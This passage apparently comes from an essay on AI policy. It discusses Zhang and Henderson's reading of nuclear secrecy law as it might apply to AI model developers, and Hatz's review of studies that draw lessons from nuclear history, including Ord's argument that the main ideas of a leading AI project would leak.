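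They distinguish between closed and open models. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter would be secret. Users of an open-weight model can remove its filters, so the parameters might be secret as soon as training put the information there. The developer could not recall the model after releasing it. In August 2025 Anthropic said it had built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, but this protects only a model that Anthropic runs itself.

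The criminal penalties depend on what the developer intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson suggest that prosecutors could cite a developer's own warnings about nuclear risks as evidence. This would unfortunately leave a company that tested its model and reported a danger more exposed to prosecution than one that never tested. Zhang and Henderson ask the government to set clear thresholds and a procedure for testing models, including those of small developers that have no contacts in Washington.

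Zhang and Henderson probably overstate how likely a developer is to be liable, because no higher court ever approved the reading of the Act that Judge Warren accepted. In any case, the Act covers nuclear information, so a paper on training language models is not Restricted Data, even if somebody later uses such a model to study uranium.

### Lessons that AI researchers have drawn

Most of the 43 studies that Hatz reviews draw on nuclear history for ideas about inspections, treaties, military strategy or safety rules. She discusses only three on secrecy in research: one by Katja Grace on Szilard, one by Toby Ord, and one by Zaidi and Dafoe.

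Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and examples of policies that failed, and it makes radical policies somewhat more acceptable to consider. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, researchers can still learn from finding out why. She also suspects that AI may be changing too fast for the research to keep up. Early studies compared it with the 1940s and later ones with treaties and inspections, so the best comparison may have changed by the time a study appears.

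Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy can badly damage discussion inside an organisation and the trust that governments need to cooperate. Szilard told senators much the same in 1945, when he said the wartime project's rules had delayed the realisation that a bomb was possible. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the early attempts at international control are a single case with an incomplete record. Other authors in Hatz's review add that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI in the way they agreed about the bomb after Hiroshima.

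Ord doubts that the leading AI project could keep its lead long enough to leave much of the safety work until powerful systems are nearly ready. Some people have proposed this delay because researchers will know better by then what they are dealing with. But Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos despite its strict security, and Ord thinks the main ideas would leak from an equally secure AI project, so rivals would stay close behind.

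The nuclear record supports only the first half of that argument. The main ideas did leak, but the Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima, partly because it had to find uranium and make plutonium. The second half has better support in AI, where followers have stayed within months of the leaders with much less hardware, and a rival that stole a finished model would not have to train one.
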